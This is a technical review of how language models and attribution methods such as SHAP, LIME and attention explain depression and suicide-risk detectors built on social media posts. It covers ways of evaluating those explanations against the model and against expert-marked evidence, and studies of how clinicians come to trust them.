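In the invented post "I was diagnosed last year and I cannot sleep", SHAP attributes two thirds of the rise in the toy detector's score to "diagnosed". An LLM that receives only the post and the label "depressed" will probably write about insomnia, the obvious symptom. If it also receives the SHAP values, it can report that "diagnosed" contributed most, and a developer can check that claim.

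Three published systems give the language model very different inputs. *Detecting mental disorder on social media* (Belcastro, Cantini and colleagues, 2024) gives ChatGPT the post, the label and a weight for each word. *Incorporating Word Count Information into Depression Risk Summary Generation* (Preiss and Chen, 2024) gives a small LLM, Mistral-7B, phrases selected with SHAP. DORIS, the system described in *Depression Detection on Social Media with Large Language Models* (Lan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), gives GPT-3.5 the verdict and prompts it for an explanation.

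| System | Classifier | What the LLM receives | What it doesn't receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belcastro and colleagues | BERTweet with an attention layer | post, label, attention weights | whether each word raised or lowered the score |
| Preiss and Chen | fine-tuned MentalRoBERTa | the longest phrases selected with SHAP | the label and the SHAP values |
| DORIS | boosted decision trees | mood summary, posts with symptoms, label | which inputs the trees relied on |

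### ChatGPT and a list of attention weights

Belcastro and colleagues start with BERTweet, a BERT-like model trained on tweets, and add a recurrent network and an attention layer that ignores punctuation and common words. Their classifier was 99.1% accurate on Reddit posts labelled depressed or not, but only 66.4% accurate on a dataset with three levels of depression. All the printed examples come from the second dataset.

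Belcastro and colleagues give ChatGPT the words in order of weight and ask for a commentary of up to 100 words. Their prompt tells ChatGPT not to add information that isn't in the list or make its own deductions, and it includes a worked example with the same label. They conclude that this keeps the commentary close to the classifier's explanation, but their examples don't support that well.

In the first example, the classifier labelled a post about antidepressants "severely depressed". ChatGPT's commentary quotes "aloneness" and "increased dose", but none of those words is among the 14 listed with weights. It doesn't quote "time", which has the fourth-highest weight.

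The commentary on a "moderately depressed" post contains a worse error. ChatGPT wrote that the weights highlight "dead", "tired" and "hurting", but "dead" appears in neither the post nor the list of weighted words. A clinician could easily take that word as a sign of suicidal thoughts. The commentary also leaves out "sleeping", the word with the second-highest weight, and ends with advice to encourage open communication, which the prompt had ruled out.

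The third post is by someone whose engagement had ended the night before. The classifier labeled it "not depressed" and put the highest attention weights on "low", "day" and "lost". ChatGPT reported that "low" and "lost" had significant weight, which makes it sound as if the writer is not depressed *because* they feel low and lost. Attention weights have no sign, so ChatGPT could not tell whether "low" counted for or against the label.

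*Explainable Detection of Depression Status Shifts from User Digital Traces* (Belcastro, Gervino and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, built by some of the same researchers, that covers a user's whole history. A BERT-type classifier grades each post, and an algorithm divides the timeline of daily scores into phases. An LLM then describes each phase from its posts, average severity and trend. Other LLMs rated the reports on a scale of 1 to 5. Leaving the severity and trend out of the prompt lowered the overall rating only from 4.1 to 3.8, so the LLM probably writes mostly from the posts.

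In one user's history, the classifier rated a post disclosing a diagnosis of major depressive disorder as severe, with a probability of 0.914, but rated a later post, in which the user anticipated their own suicide, as only moderate. The LLM's report for that period rightly describes recurrent suicidal thoughts. This is useful to a clinician, but it hides that the classifier underrated the more alarming post.

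### Phrases selected with SHAP

Preiss and Chen built their system for CLPsych 2024, a shared task in which teams looked for evidence supporting a Reddit user's assigned suicide-risk level. There are four levels: none, low, moderate and severe. The system works as follows:

1. The classifier learns from posts labelled with their author's risk level. Each post begins with a few added phrases, such as "High emotional sadness", based on word counts from LIWC.
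2. SHAP's partition explainer finds phrases that contribute to the highest-risk prediction. The program joins neighbouring phrases and drops any with only one content word.
3. The program sorts the remaining phrases by length and keeps the longest ones up to a limit.
4. Mistral-7B summarises the emotions, thoughts, social support, mental health issues and risk factors "indicating depressed or suicidal thoughts" in those phrases.

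Several steps lose information about the classifier. The second step drops any word that SHAP highlights on its own, such as "diagnosed", however large its SHAP value. The third step favours long phrases over influential ones. Mistral's prompt omits the risk level and assumes depressed or suicidal thoughts, so the summary cannot explain why the classifier chose "low" instead of "severe". Quotations from the user's own writing also can't show whether an added phrase such as "High emotional sadness" changed the score.

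Giving Mistral only the phrases helps by leaving it less material from which to make up a story. Preiss and Chen found few invented details, and only one of the 125 summaries was nonsensical. They also ran Mistral on their own computers, so the posts never went to an outside company.

The classifier chose the right level for 51% of posts in a balanced test, where random guessing would get 25%. The same person's posts could appear in both the training and test data, so accuracy on new users may be lower. But some errors probably come from the labels, since every post is labeled with its author's risk level, even if the post is about something else.

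The highlights did much better. Their recall against expert-marked evidence was 0.850, or 0.958 excluding the 14 users who had at least one post with no highlights. Preiss and Chen also checked 136 highlights by hand and judged 88% acceptable, 6% irrelevant to suicide risk, 5% too short to carry enough meaning and 1% inconsistent. Many highlights contained sentence fragments, such as one that broke off at "one way or".

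A classifier that is wrong about half the time can still find good evidence, because finding relevant phrases is easier than judging the level of risk. Suppose someone at moderate risk writes that they are "feeling so hopeless", and the classifier chooses "severe". An expert would mark the phrase as evidence of moderate risk. If SHAP highlights it as a reason for "severe", the highlight counts as a match even though the classifier chose the wrong risk level.

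The task is also easier because the posts come from r/SuicideWatch, a forum about suicidal thoughts, where many long phrases would be relevant whichever model selected them. A good control would be to train the same classifier on shuffled risk levels and leave the rest of the system unchanged. If recall stayed near 0.850, the highlights would not be evidence that the original classifier had learned anything about risk.

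### A verdict without the classifier's reasons

DORIS uses GPT-3.5 both before and after the classifier. A text-embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, first finds the posts most similar to descriptions of the nine DSM-5 symptoms of depression. GPT-3.5 marks which symptoms each of those posts shows, and averaging the marks over all the user's posts gives nine numbers, one for each symptom. GPT-3.5 also summarises the user's most emotional posts in date order as a "mood course".

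The boosted trees classify the user as depressed or not, using the nine symptom numbers and embeddings of the mood course, the emotional posts and the user's whole history. GPT-3.5 then gets the mood course, the posts with symptoms and the classification, and writes an explanation.

That prompt does not show which inputs the trees relied on. When Lan and colleagues removed the embedding of the whole history, their main performance measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, fell from 0.813 to 0.782. Removing the mood course lowered it only to 0.793. The embedding of the whole history therefore improves the classifier's performance, but GPT-3.5 cannot mention it in the explanation. If the trees flagged someone because many of their posts were about medication, GPT-3.5 would still write about symptoms and mood.

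In the one explanation that Lan and colleagues print, GPT-3.5 begins by writing that the judgment of depression "appears to be accurate". It cites agitation, depressed mood, weight loss and a desire for isolation over several months as enough for a diagnosis. However, the DSM-5 requires at least five of nine symptoms within the same two weeks, and a desire for isolation is not one of the nine. The verdict may be right, but a reader could mistake this text for a second opinion, when the researchers had given GPT-3.5 the answer and asked it for supporting reasons.

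### Testing with the opposite verdict

An LLM that is given a label can justify a wrong one as fluently as a correct one. ChatGPT could have done this when it wrote MentaLLaMA's training rationales, because it was given the labels. A wrong label is easier to justify from a user's history, because almost anyone's posts contain something that could support either label.

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, asked GPT-4 to argue for the second-best answers to 500 commonsense questions. Crowd workers rated how convincing those answers were on a scale from 1 to 5, and their average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 after they read the arguments. The prompt told GPT-4 to convince its audience, which is a stronger instruction than the one in DORIS.

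LLMs also produce unlikely explanations when they are free to decline. In Zuo, Plank and Peng's *EVADE* (2025), four open models had to explain each of three possible labels for how two sentences relate, unless a label had no reasonable justification. Three of the models explained all three labels for practically every pair, and the fourth explained an average of 2.87. Human experts explained an average of only 1.76 labels per pair.

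Attributions don't always prevent this. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had LLMs turn SHAP values into explanations of unfavourable decisions about loans, jobs and education. For a third of the students, the three most important features all counted in their favour. Two of the models then described favourable features as risks, for example by mentioning past difficulties to students who had never failed a class.

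A developer can check for the same problem in a depression detector by giving the LLM the opposite verdict:

1. Have the LLM explain the classifier's real verdict.
2. Change only the verdict in the prompt and have the LLM write a second explanation.
3. Show both to clinicians, without revealing which verdict was real, and ask them to pick it out.

For the invented post, the explanation for "depressed" might cite insomnia and an earlier diagnosis. The explanation for "not depressed" might say that the post mentions no low mood or loss of interest, and that the diagnosis was a year ago. Both sound reasonable. If clinicians can't identify the classifier's actual label more often than chance, the explanations give them no reason to trust that label.

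Showing the two explanations together probably makes the test stricter. In Zuo and colleagues' experiment, Llama-70B rated the validity of its own explanations at an average of 0.85 when given them one at a time, but 0.65 when given all its explanations for the same pair together.

Even if clinicians can tell the real verdict from the false one, the explanation may not describe the classifier. The LLM may have written a weaker case for the false verdict because the post itself didn't support it. A developer can test whether the explanation depends on the classifier's attributions by changing them while keeping the post and verdict the same. If "diagnosed" and "sleep" swap values, for example, the explanation should change to match.

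In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) reversed the signs in SHAP tables for data on football matches, loans and students, then asked four LLMs to describe the results. The LLMs gave between 15% and 31% of the signs in their original direction, apparently because their descriptions followed what was plausible rather than what was in the table. With a depression detector, such errors would hide the faults a developer is looking for. For example, if the word "hopeless" lowered the score, the LLM might well write that it had raised it.

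Neither Belcastro and colleagues, Preiss and Chen, nor Lan and colleagues report testing their text with an opposite verdict or altered attributions.

### Checking the text against the attributions

The best argument for using two models is that the label comes from a classifier that a developer can test without the LLM. In Lan and colleagues' data, where one user in 20 was depressed, ChatGPT alone had a recall of 0.71 but a precision of 0.0875. DORIS had a recall of 0.79 and a precision of 0.76. In a test set with 200 depressed users and 3,800 others, ChatGPT would have found 142 depressed users and wrongly flagged about 1,480 people, while DORIS would have found 158 and wrongly flagged 50. A developer can also replace the LLM that writes the explanations without changing any labels.

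The second advantage is that a program can check the text against the attributions. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues propose a method in which another LLM lists each feature the text mentions, with its stated importance, direction and value, and a program compares the list with the SHAP table. The method flagged all 60 narratives written from deliberately altered tables and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct ones.

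He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, sent the errors back to the LLM for correction. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, unfaithful narratives fell from 30 to 3 out of 100. But when another LLM also suggested ways to improve the prose's flow, the order of importance became less accurate on four of the five datasets. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that accuracy also depended on the LLM, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 giving the right direction for 98.6% of features and GPT-4o mini for 71.2%.

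When the features are words, part of the check needs no LLM. A search for quoted words that are missing from the list would have caught "dead" in ChatGPT's commentary. A developer can also measure how much an explanation leaves out. *NEURON* (2026) reports that its clinical narratives covered 94.2% of the total SHAP contribution. For the invented post, an explanation that mentions only "cannot sleep" covers 33%, so the developer could reject it for leaving out "diagnosed".

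None of these checks can correct attributions that are themselves misleading, as attention weights can be.

DORIS gives its LLM no attributions, so this kind of check isn't currently possible. The prompt could be changed to list the TreeSHAP value of each of the nine symptoms, along with the combined value of all the embeddings, labelled "general content of the posts". If the embeddings accounted for most of the score, the explanation should include this, even though nobody could then name the symptoms or posts that led to the verdict.

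## Testing explanations against the model and against expert-marked evidence

Researchers test an explanation's faithfulness by changing the post and rerunning the detector, and its plausibility by comparing it with the passages that experts marked. For the invented post "I was diagnosed last year and I cannot sleep", different explanations score best on the two kinds of test.

### Removing the cited words, or keeping only them

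Researchers usually test faithfulness with two measures from ERASER, a benchmark for models that give reasons for their labels. Many papers use them, including *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026).

comprehensiveness = score of the full post − score without the cited words

sufficiency = score of the full post − score with only the cited words

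A high comprehensiveness score means the detector needed the cited words to make its prediction. A low sufficiency score means those words alone were nearly enough, so lower is better despite the name.

The toy detector gives the full post a score of 0.80. Removing "diagnosed" lowers the score to 0.40, while removing "cannot" and "sleep" instead lowers it to 0.60. An explanation that cites "diagnosed" therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.40 and a sufficiency of 0.20, while one that cites "cannot sleep" has a comprehensiveness of 0.20 and a sufficiency of 0.40. The "cannot sleep" explanation is more clinical but less faithful on both measures, even though it cites more words.

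*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) uses a yes-or-no version of the two tests that counts only whether the label changes. At a cut-off of 0.50, "diagnosed" passes both tests and "cannot sleep" fails both. Here a higher sufficiency is better, so anyone comparing papers has to check which convention each one follows.

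Longer explanations have an advantage. Citing all three removable words gives a comprehensiveness of 0.70 and a sufficiency of 0, the best possible result. Sun and colleagues therefore compare explanations with the same number of words and include a baseline of randomly chosen words.

Each measure can also be misleading. Citing "diagnosed" and "sleep" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.70, the same as citing all three words, because removing "cannot" has no effect once the other two are gone. Only the sufficiency of 0.20 shows that a word is missing. Comprehensiveness also fails for the detector that responds to either "hopeless" or "empty". If a post contains both, an explanation that cites only one scores zero because the other word still triggers the detector.

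The results also depend on how the researcher removes a word. With the mask from the SHAP example, every score without "diagnosed" is 0.20 higher, so hiding that word gives 0.60 instead of 0.40. Both explanations then score the same 0.20 on both measures.

Tests that remove words and record the model's score probably favour LIME and SHAP, which find important words in the same way. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, warns that such metrics do not measure the true reasons behind a prediction and that their results don't agree well across settings.

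A researcher can't delete a free-text rationale such as "the author seems worn out" from a post that doesn't contain those words, but can ask the model for quotations instead. Another option is *simulatability*, which Sun and colleagues measure by training a second model to predict the first one's labels, with and without the explanations. If the explanations improve its predictions, they contain information about how the first model behaves. But a written rationale such as "these are signs of depression" reveals the label, so the method suits highlighted words better.

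### Measuring agreement with an expert

Suppose an expert marks "cannot sleep" in the example post. *Span recall* is the share of the expert's passages that the explanation includes. *Token F1* applies the usual F1 score to individual words, counting the words that the expert marked as correct. *Cohen's kappa* also compares individual words, but it corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

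| Highlighted words | Span recall | Token F1 | Kappa | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cannot sleep" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| "sleep" | 0 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| "diagnosed" | 0 | 0 | −0.17 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| the whole post | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |

Highlighting "diagnosed" scores higher than highlighting "cannot sleep" on both tests against the model, but it scores zero on every measure of agreement with the expert. Highlighting the whole post has the best score in three of the five columns, even though it is useless to a reader. Kappa shows this problem most clearly, because marking everything agrees with the expert no better than chance.

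Experts can also rate a finished explanation. This works for free text and lets experts credit good evidence they would not have marked unprompted. However, raters often disagree, as the three who judged Bao and colleagues' excerpts did, and they can't tell whether the model used the stated reason.

### Three language models and 1,017 marked posts

In *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025) had clinical psychologists and other licensed professionals annotate 1,017 social media posts averaging 91 words. The annotators highlighted passages that expressed depression and chose from 12 symptoms based on the DSM-5. Three LLMs then classified each post by whether it showed signs of depression and explained their answers by quoting phrases and naming symptoms.

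A program searched each explanation for the experts' passages, allowing for small changes in wording, and for keywords that matched the symptoms. GPT-4.1 rated how coherent each explanation was.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Span recall | Symptom F1 | Coherence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.618 | 0.546 | 4.93 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 0.578 | 0.587 | 4.99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 0.464 | 0.588 | 4.94 |
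| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 0.454 | 0.592 | 4.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 0.569 | 0.626 | 4.93 |

The explanations received almost perfect coherence ratings but left out 38% to 55% of the passages that experts had marked. Adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-4.1's coherence but lowered its recall. A clinician using an interface that showed only the coherence rating would not be able to tell what was missing.

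GPT-4.1 was one of the three models compared, and it also rated the coherence of all three models' explanations. It did not obviously favour its own, since it rated the others almost as highly, but ratings between 4.93 and 4.99 hardly distinguish one explanation from another. Even so, coherence makes up 30% of the combined score that Bolegave and Bhattacharya use to rank the models. It adds almost 0.30 to each model's score, which is over 40% of the total.

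Span recall measures plausibility, because it compares the explanation with expert-marked evidence and not with the model. Bolegave and Bhattacharya instead call it a measure of faithfulness.

In the printed example, Claude found all five expert-marked passages by quoting every clause of the post. GPT-4.1 labeled the writer's remark about barely functioning as a sign of both fatigue and lost interest, neither of which the experts had chosen. Both readings seem reasonable, so a low symptom score doesn't always mean the explanation was wrong.

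### Fifteen teams and the same suicide-risk posts

The CLPsych 2024 shared task, in which Preiss and Chen took part, allows many systems to be compared on the same evidence. In *Overview of the CLPsych 2024 Shared Task*, Chim, Tsakalidis and colleagues (2024) report that teams received 162 posts by 125 users of r/SuicideWatch, along with the risk level experts had assigned to each user. The teams' highlights and summaries had to justify this level, not explain a detector.

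Two graduate students in clinical psychology marked the reference passages. On 13 posts that both had marked, their agreement was 0.96 on a lenient version of F1. The main measure for the teams was

recall = average, over the expert's passages, of the similarity to the closest highlight

The similarity comes from BERTScore, which uses a BERT-type model to compare the meaning of two texts. A system that misses a passage still gets credit for its most similar highlight, so even poor systems score high. Precision, which matches each highlight to the most similar expert-marked passage, ranged only from 0.888 to 0.917 across the teams' best entries. One of those entries had a recall of just 0.577.

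Plain recall is also biased towards long highlights, so Chim and colleagues report a weighted version too. If a system's highlights are longer in total than the expert's, the weighted version multiplies its recall by the expert's length divided by the system's. In the example post, highlighting all nine words when the expert marked two would multiply recall by 2/9, or 0.22.

This correction changes the ranking. Blanco-Cuaresma (2024), in *Psychological Assessments with Large Language Models*, prompted a seven-billion-parameter model on a laptop and used a formal grammar to restrict its output to words from the post, in their original order. The entry came 10th by plain recall but would have come third by weighted recall. The table shows this entry and four others, with ranks among the 15 teams' best entries by plain recall.

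| How the system found its highlights | Recall | Rank | Weighted recall | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentence classifiers, with an LLM as backup | 0.944 | 1 | 0.489 | 13 |
| prompted 70-billion-parameter LLM | 0.943 | 2 | 0.527 | 11 |
| Blanco-Cuaresma's prompted LLM | 0.907 | 10 | 0.738 | 3 |
| attention weights from a hierarchical network | 0.886 | 12 | 0.784 | 1 |
| SHAP phrases (Preiss and Chen) | 0.850 | 14 | 0.630 | 5 |

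The winner by plain recall falls to 13th, and the system based on attention weights rises from 12th to first. Its highlights were closer to the expert's in length, but this doesn't show that attention explains detectors best, because nobody tested whether the highlights were faithful to the model. Each team also chose its own model, training data and rules, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation method.

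Systems did worse on users at lower risk. Blanco-Cuaresma's system had a weighted recall of 0.677 for low-risk users and 0.759 for high-risk users, though the low-risk group had only 13 users. Chim and colleagues found the same pattern in precision across the teams. Lower-risk users may use subtler language. If so, highlights in everyday posts about low mood or worry could be worse than these figures suggest.

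The measure for summaries is even weaker. It uses a language model to estimate how likely each sentence is to contradict the expert's summary, so a vague summary with almost no content can score well. The team with a highlight recall of 0.577 ranked last for highlights but seventh of 14 for summary consistency.

### A tagger that learns where experts mark

*Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (Shelat, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,635 Reddit posts by 153 authors. Annotators gave each post one of four levels of suicide risk, then marked the exact words that supported that rating.

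Their scoring rule is stricter about length. A highlight counts if it contains the expert's passage or is contained in it, and is no more than three times as long. If the expert marked "cannot sleep", then "sleep" and "year and I cannot sleep" would both count, but the whole post would not. Each post gets an F1 score, and the final result is the average.

Posts with no marked evidence get a perfect 1.0 if the system highlights nothing. There are 588 of them, so a program that never highlighted anything would score 0.36 on the full collection. Readers need that baseline to interpret the results:

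- A tagger trained on the annotators' marks, which labels each word as inside or outside a supporting passage, scored 0.7787.
- A model that received a written description of evidence, and had to find passages that fit it, scored 0.4830.

Written definitions had worked well on another part of the same task. When Shelat and colleagues gave a model the codebook's definitions of 24 clinical factors, such as hopelessness, its score for recognising them rose from 0.3795 to 0.6172. They attribute the contrast to the codebook, which defines hopelessness but not which words justify a risk level. A system can learn which words do so only from the annotators' past choices.

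An evidence score partly measures how well a system has learned the annotators' habits, such as how much of a sentence to mark. This may be another reason the prompted LLMs in Bao and colleagues' study matched the marked words much worse than the fine-tuned models did.

Like the separate excerpt-picking model in Bao and colleagues' study, the tagger does not explain the classifier. In the final system, which came third of 53 teams, seven taggers receive the post and the predicted risk level but no information about how the risk models produced it. If the predicted level were wrong, the taggers would search for evidence of that wrong level.

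The one small exception is a set of three handwritten rules that use only the highlighted passage and can raise the risk level if it describes a completed act. On the eight posts where a rule fired, the evidence did change the verdict, correcting seven and making one wrong.

Shelat and colleagues also tested whether the passages that experts marked as evidence of suicide risk could be used to recognise the 24 clinical factors. A model trained on those passages alone scored 0.1897, while one trained on random text of the same length from the same posts scored 0.1900. Passages marked for suicide risk are therefore a poor substitute for marks about particular symptoms, even in the same posts.

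### Several methods on one classifier

No published study appears to compare LIME, SHAP, attention and LLM-written rationales on a single depression or anxiety detector. The closest study of mental-health text is *Detecting and Explaining Crisis* (2017), which applied LIME and attention to neural classifiers of posts by people in crisis. It scored explanations by how many words and word pairs they shared with reference explanations. LIME did much better than attention, with 0.536 against 0.406 on one overlap score, for example.

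According to the paper, this is unsurprising because LIME directly measures which inputs influence a prediction. But overlap with a reference tests plausibility, so a more faithful method would score higher only if the network relied on the words people expected.

On other kinds of text, there are comparisons that use the model itself. Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, ran six explanation methods on the same fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. They also asked GPT-4 which words supported each label. GPT-4 saw the text and the label but had no access to the classifier. These are the results for classifying short newsgroup posts by topic:

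| Source of the explanation | Comprehensiveness, BERT | Sufficiency, BERT | Comprehensiveness, RoBERTa | Sufficiency, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.89 | −0.06 | 0.84 | −0.09 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Raw attention | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Input × gradient | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
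| Attention rollout | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.65 |

Shapley values and LIME did best, as expected, since they work by removing words, like these tests. The negative sufficiency means the classifier was slightly more confident when it was given only the cited words, probably because the rest of the text contained evidence against the label. The texts averaged only 24 to 29 words. Yang and colleagues found that Shapley values are harder to estimate on longer texts, so the advantage could shrink there.

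GPT-4's result is the most relevant to mental health. Its choices scored better than the classifier's own attention weights, although it had no information about how the classifier worked. This can happen because a good topic classifier relies on the same words that any reader would pick, such as a team's name in a post about hockey. On a detector that relied on "diagnosed", GPT-4 would probably cite the insomnia and score badly. A rationale that passes these tests on an easy task may therefore have passed because the classifier relied on the obvious words, and it might not reveal a shortcut when a classifier uses one.

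Lu and Ma conclude that explanations can be both faithful and plausible, partly because the top four words from Shapley values and LIME overlapped with GPT-4's by more than 60% in two of the tasks. However, the texts in those tasks averaged between seven and nine words, so four words picked at random would already overlap by roughly 45% to 54%. Lu and Ma also used GPT-4 in place of a human expert, after checking its rankings against one researcher's.

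Sun and colleagues instead found a conflict between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotations when they compared Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients on BERT and BART models that judge whether one text supports or contradicts another. Highlights of single words scored best on comprehensiveness, but Sun reports that they often matched human annotations worse than a random baseline. Pairs of phrases matched the annotations better but scored lower on comprehensiveness.

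The two results may differ because the tasks differ. A film review or a request to play a song often contains an obvious keyword, whereas checking a claim requires a reader to connect two texts. Posts about depression vary in a similar way. "I want to die" is clear without context, but a reader has to infer lost pleasure from "I used to love Sundays."

### Quotations from a language model against attributions

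Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, studied four open LLMs that classified film reviews, news articles that might describe forced labour, and claims about climate change. The models explained their answers by quoting the words that supported them.

Agreement with human annotators fell as the task became harder. Kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on English film reviews, between 0.12 and 0.48 on the forced-labour articles, and between 0.12 and 0.24 on the climate claims. The human annotators of the climate claims agreed with one another at only 0.36, which is a fairer benchmark for those scores than perfect agreement. In the forced-labour articles, agreement was better for indicators with telltale words, such as excessive overtime, than for vaguer ones, such as abuse of vulnerability. In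 depression posts, agreement may likewise be better for insomnia than for worthlessness.

Brandl and Eberle also tested faithfulness on the reviews and articles. They masked words a few at a time and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer fell relative to the alternative. Masking the words the LLM had quoted produced the steepest early drop, ahead of two gradient-based attribution methods.

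The comparison was uneven, though. The quotations came without a ranking of their words, so Brandl and Eberle ranked the words by testing each one on the model, then masked those with the largest effect first. For the attribution methods, they used each method's own ranking. When they masked the quoted words in random order, the sharp early drop disappeared. The quotations evidently contained words that mattered, but the LLM had not identified which mattered most.

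Words chosen by human annotators, ranked in the same way, did nearly as well as the LLM's own quotations. The annotators knew nothing about the model, so this result resembles GPT-4's success in Lu and Ma's study. An LLM may quote influential words because they are obviously relevant, without special insight into its own processing.

The attributions often gave the most weight to formatting, such as the marker that opens a text, and to names of news agencies, dates and places. This list would be useless to a clinician, but the agency names could be the most valuable part for a developer, because the model might be using them as a shortcut. The equivalent in a depression detector would be the name of a forum, which neither an expert nor a well-written rationale is likely to mention.

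### When the methods disagree

Studies also disagree about which method is best. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, compared integrated gradients, attention rollout and SHAP on one film-review classifier and preferred integrated gradients, which ranked near the bottom of Lu and Ma's table. SHAP looked noisy and changed with its settings, while attention rollout often highlighted punctuation and other structural tokens. But Kancharla judged the explanations by inspecting them and counted highlights as faithful if the words could plausibly have influenced the prediction. That criterion favours methods that highlight words like "wonderful", whether or not the classifier relied on them.

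LIME's ranking varies just as much. On film reviews from the same collection, Lu and Ma found it second only to Shapley values. *LIME-LLM* (2026), which replaces words with alternatives from a language model instead of deleting them, reports a ROC-AUC of 0.681 for its own method, 34% better than ordinary LIME. That puts ordinary LIME at about 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. ROC-AUC here measures whether the words in a reference set rank above the others, whereas Lu and Ma's main tests removed words and reran the classifier, so a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

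Choosing a method for a depression detector from a ranking based on film reviews is therefore risky. A developer can test the candidate methods on the detector itself, using the same number of cited words for each and randomly selected words as a baseline. Measuring comprehensiveness and sufficiency takes little computation, since each post needs one run on the full text and two more for each explanation.

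If LIME highlights "diagnosed" and a rationale cites insomnia, running the model a few times to test those cues gives better evidence of which one it uses than an expert's marks or a vote among explanation methods, since the expert and the methods could all miss the same cue. Planted-cue tests give even stronger evidence because the developer knows in advance which words changed the label.

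## How clinicians judge and use the explanations

Many studies measure only whether clinicians like an explanation or trust a detector more because of it, and neither is evidence that the explanation improves their decisions. The main experiments on decisions concern antidepressants, skin disease and general medicine, so applying their results to detectors that use social media posts involves some guesswork.

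### What clinicians prefer

*Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025) directly compares word highlights with written rationales in a survey about intensive care. Hou and Wang trained a BERT-type classifier to predict in-hospital death from admission notes, and explained its predictions with LIME highlights, attention highlights, similar past patients, and reasons written by GPT-4. They then showed one example of each type of explanation to 32 clinicians, 25 of them nurses.

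Fifteen clinicians ranked GPT-4's written rationales first, twelve chose LIME and nobody chose attention. Twenty-one complained that the attention highlights had little to do with the outcome, and some were annoyed to see words like "of" and "with" marked. But GPT-4 wrote its rationales from only the note and the predicted label, with no information about how the classifier worked. Hou and Wang also screened out obviously wrong or irrelevant content beforehand, so we can't tell from the survey whether clinicians would notice a bad explanation.

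*CHiRPE* (2026) reports a similar preference. Its 28 clinical experts reviewed SHAP explanations of psychosis-risk predictions made from interview transcripts and strongly preferred formats that combined a graph with a written summary.

Ratings also depend on who clinicians think wrote the text. Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023), in *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, showed 83 psychiatrists and residents the same note summaries and treatment recommendations for an invented patient with depression. They told about half that an AI had produced the material and the rest that a psychiatrist had. The AI label lowered ratings of the summaries whether or not they were correct, but it lowered ratings of the recommendations only when they were correct. If a study tells clinicians that an LLM wrote the rationales, their ratings will therefore partly reflect their opinion of AI.

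Priyadarshana, Senanayake and Liang propose in *PIFU* that 12 psychologists and psychiatrists rate 200 LLM-written explanations for posts about depression and anxiety. The clinicians would score each explanation from 1 to 5 on three scales and add a comment of about 100 words. "Consistency" is how well the explanation fits the post, "reliability" is whether its evidence can be trusted to support the label, and "professionalism" is whether its reasoning makes psychological sense.

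The paper describes the protocol but reports no ratings, so we don't yet know how far the clinicians agree or what they object to. One of its sample explanations has two problems they could object to. The post says that the writer's biggest problem is overthinking everything. The explanation cites a "repeated emphasis" on overthinking, which the post mentions only once. It also calls rumination a common symptom of depression according to the DSM-5, but rumination is not one of the nine criteria.

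The scoring also needs work. Priyadarshana and colleagues define plausibility as

plausibility = (1/C) × (Σβ ⊕ Σγ) / Σ(β·γ)

where C is the number of explanations per post (two here), β is the reliability rating and γ is the professionalism rating. If ⊕ means ordinary addition, two explanations with the lowest possible ratings get a plausibility of 1, and two with the highest possible ratings get 0.2. The measure of usefulness has the same problem, and it also rises when the clinician's comment resembles the explanation. A clinician who objected to the claim about rumination would probably repeat its words, and so make the explanation look more useful.

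### How trust forms, and where it stops

Kelly (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five psychologists from the nine-person screening team of a Danish online clinic while they tried a model on four invented patients. The model uses demographic details and answers to questionnaires, including the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, to suggest treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. It shows its uncertainty and the features for and against each suggestion.

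The psychologists' trust developed in stages. They first expected the model to save time, then worked out how it reached its suggestions, weighed its uncertainty, and decided where they would rely on it. Agreement with their own judgement strongly influenced their trust. One psychologist trusted the model more because it agreed with them, but admitted that both could be wrong. Kelly likewise warns that early agreement may encourage confirmation bias.

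The explanations did help with one patient, who was afraid of bridges and heights but had low totals on the questionnaires the psychologists usually rely on. The model suggested treatment for a specific phobia, and its explanation showed that the patient had answered "yes" to having one. Several psychologists had missed that answer, and the explanation pointed them to it in the record, where they could check it.

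The clinicians would trust the model to send clear cases on to an interview, but not to turn patients away or make a diagnosis. All five saw the lack of free text as a serious weakness, because they learn a lot from what patients write.

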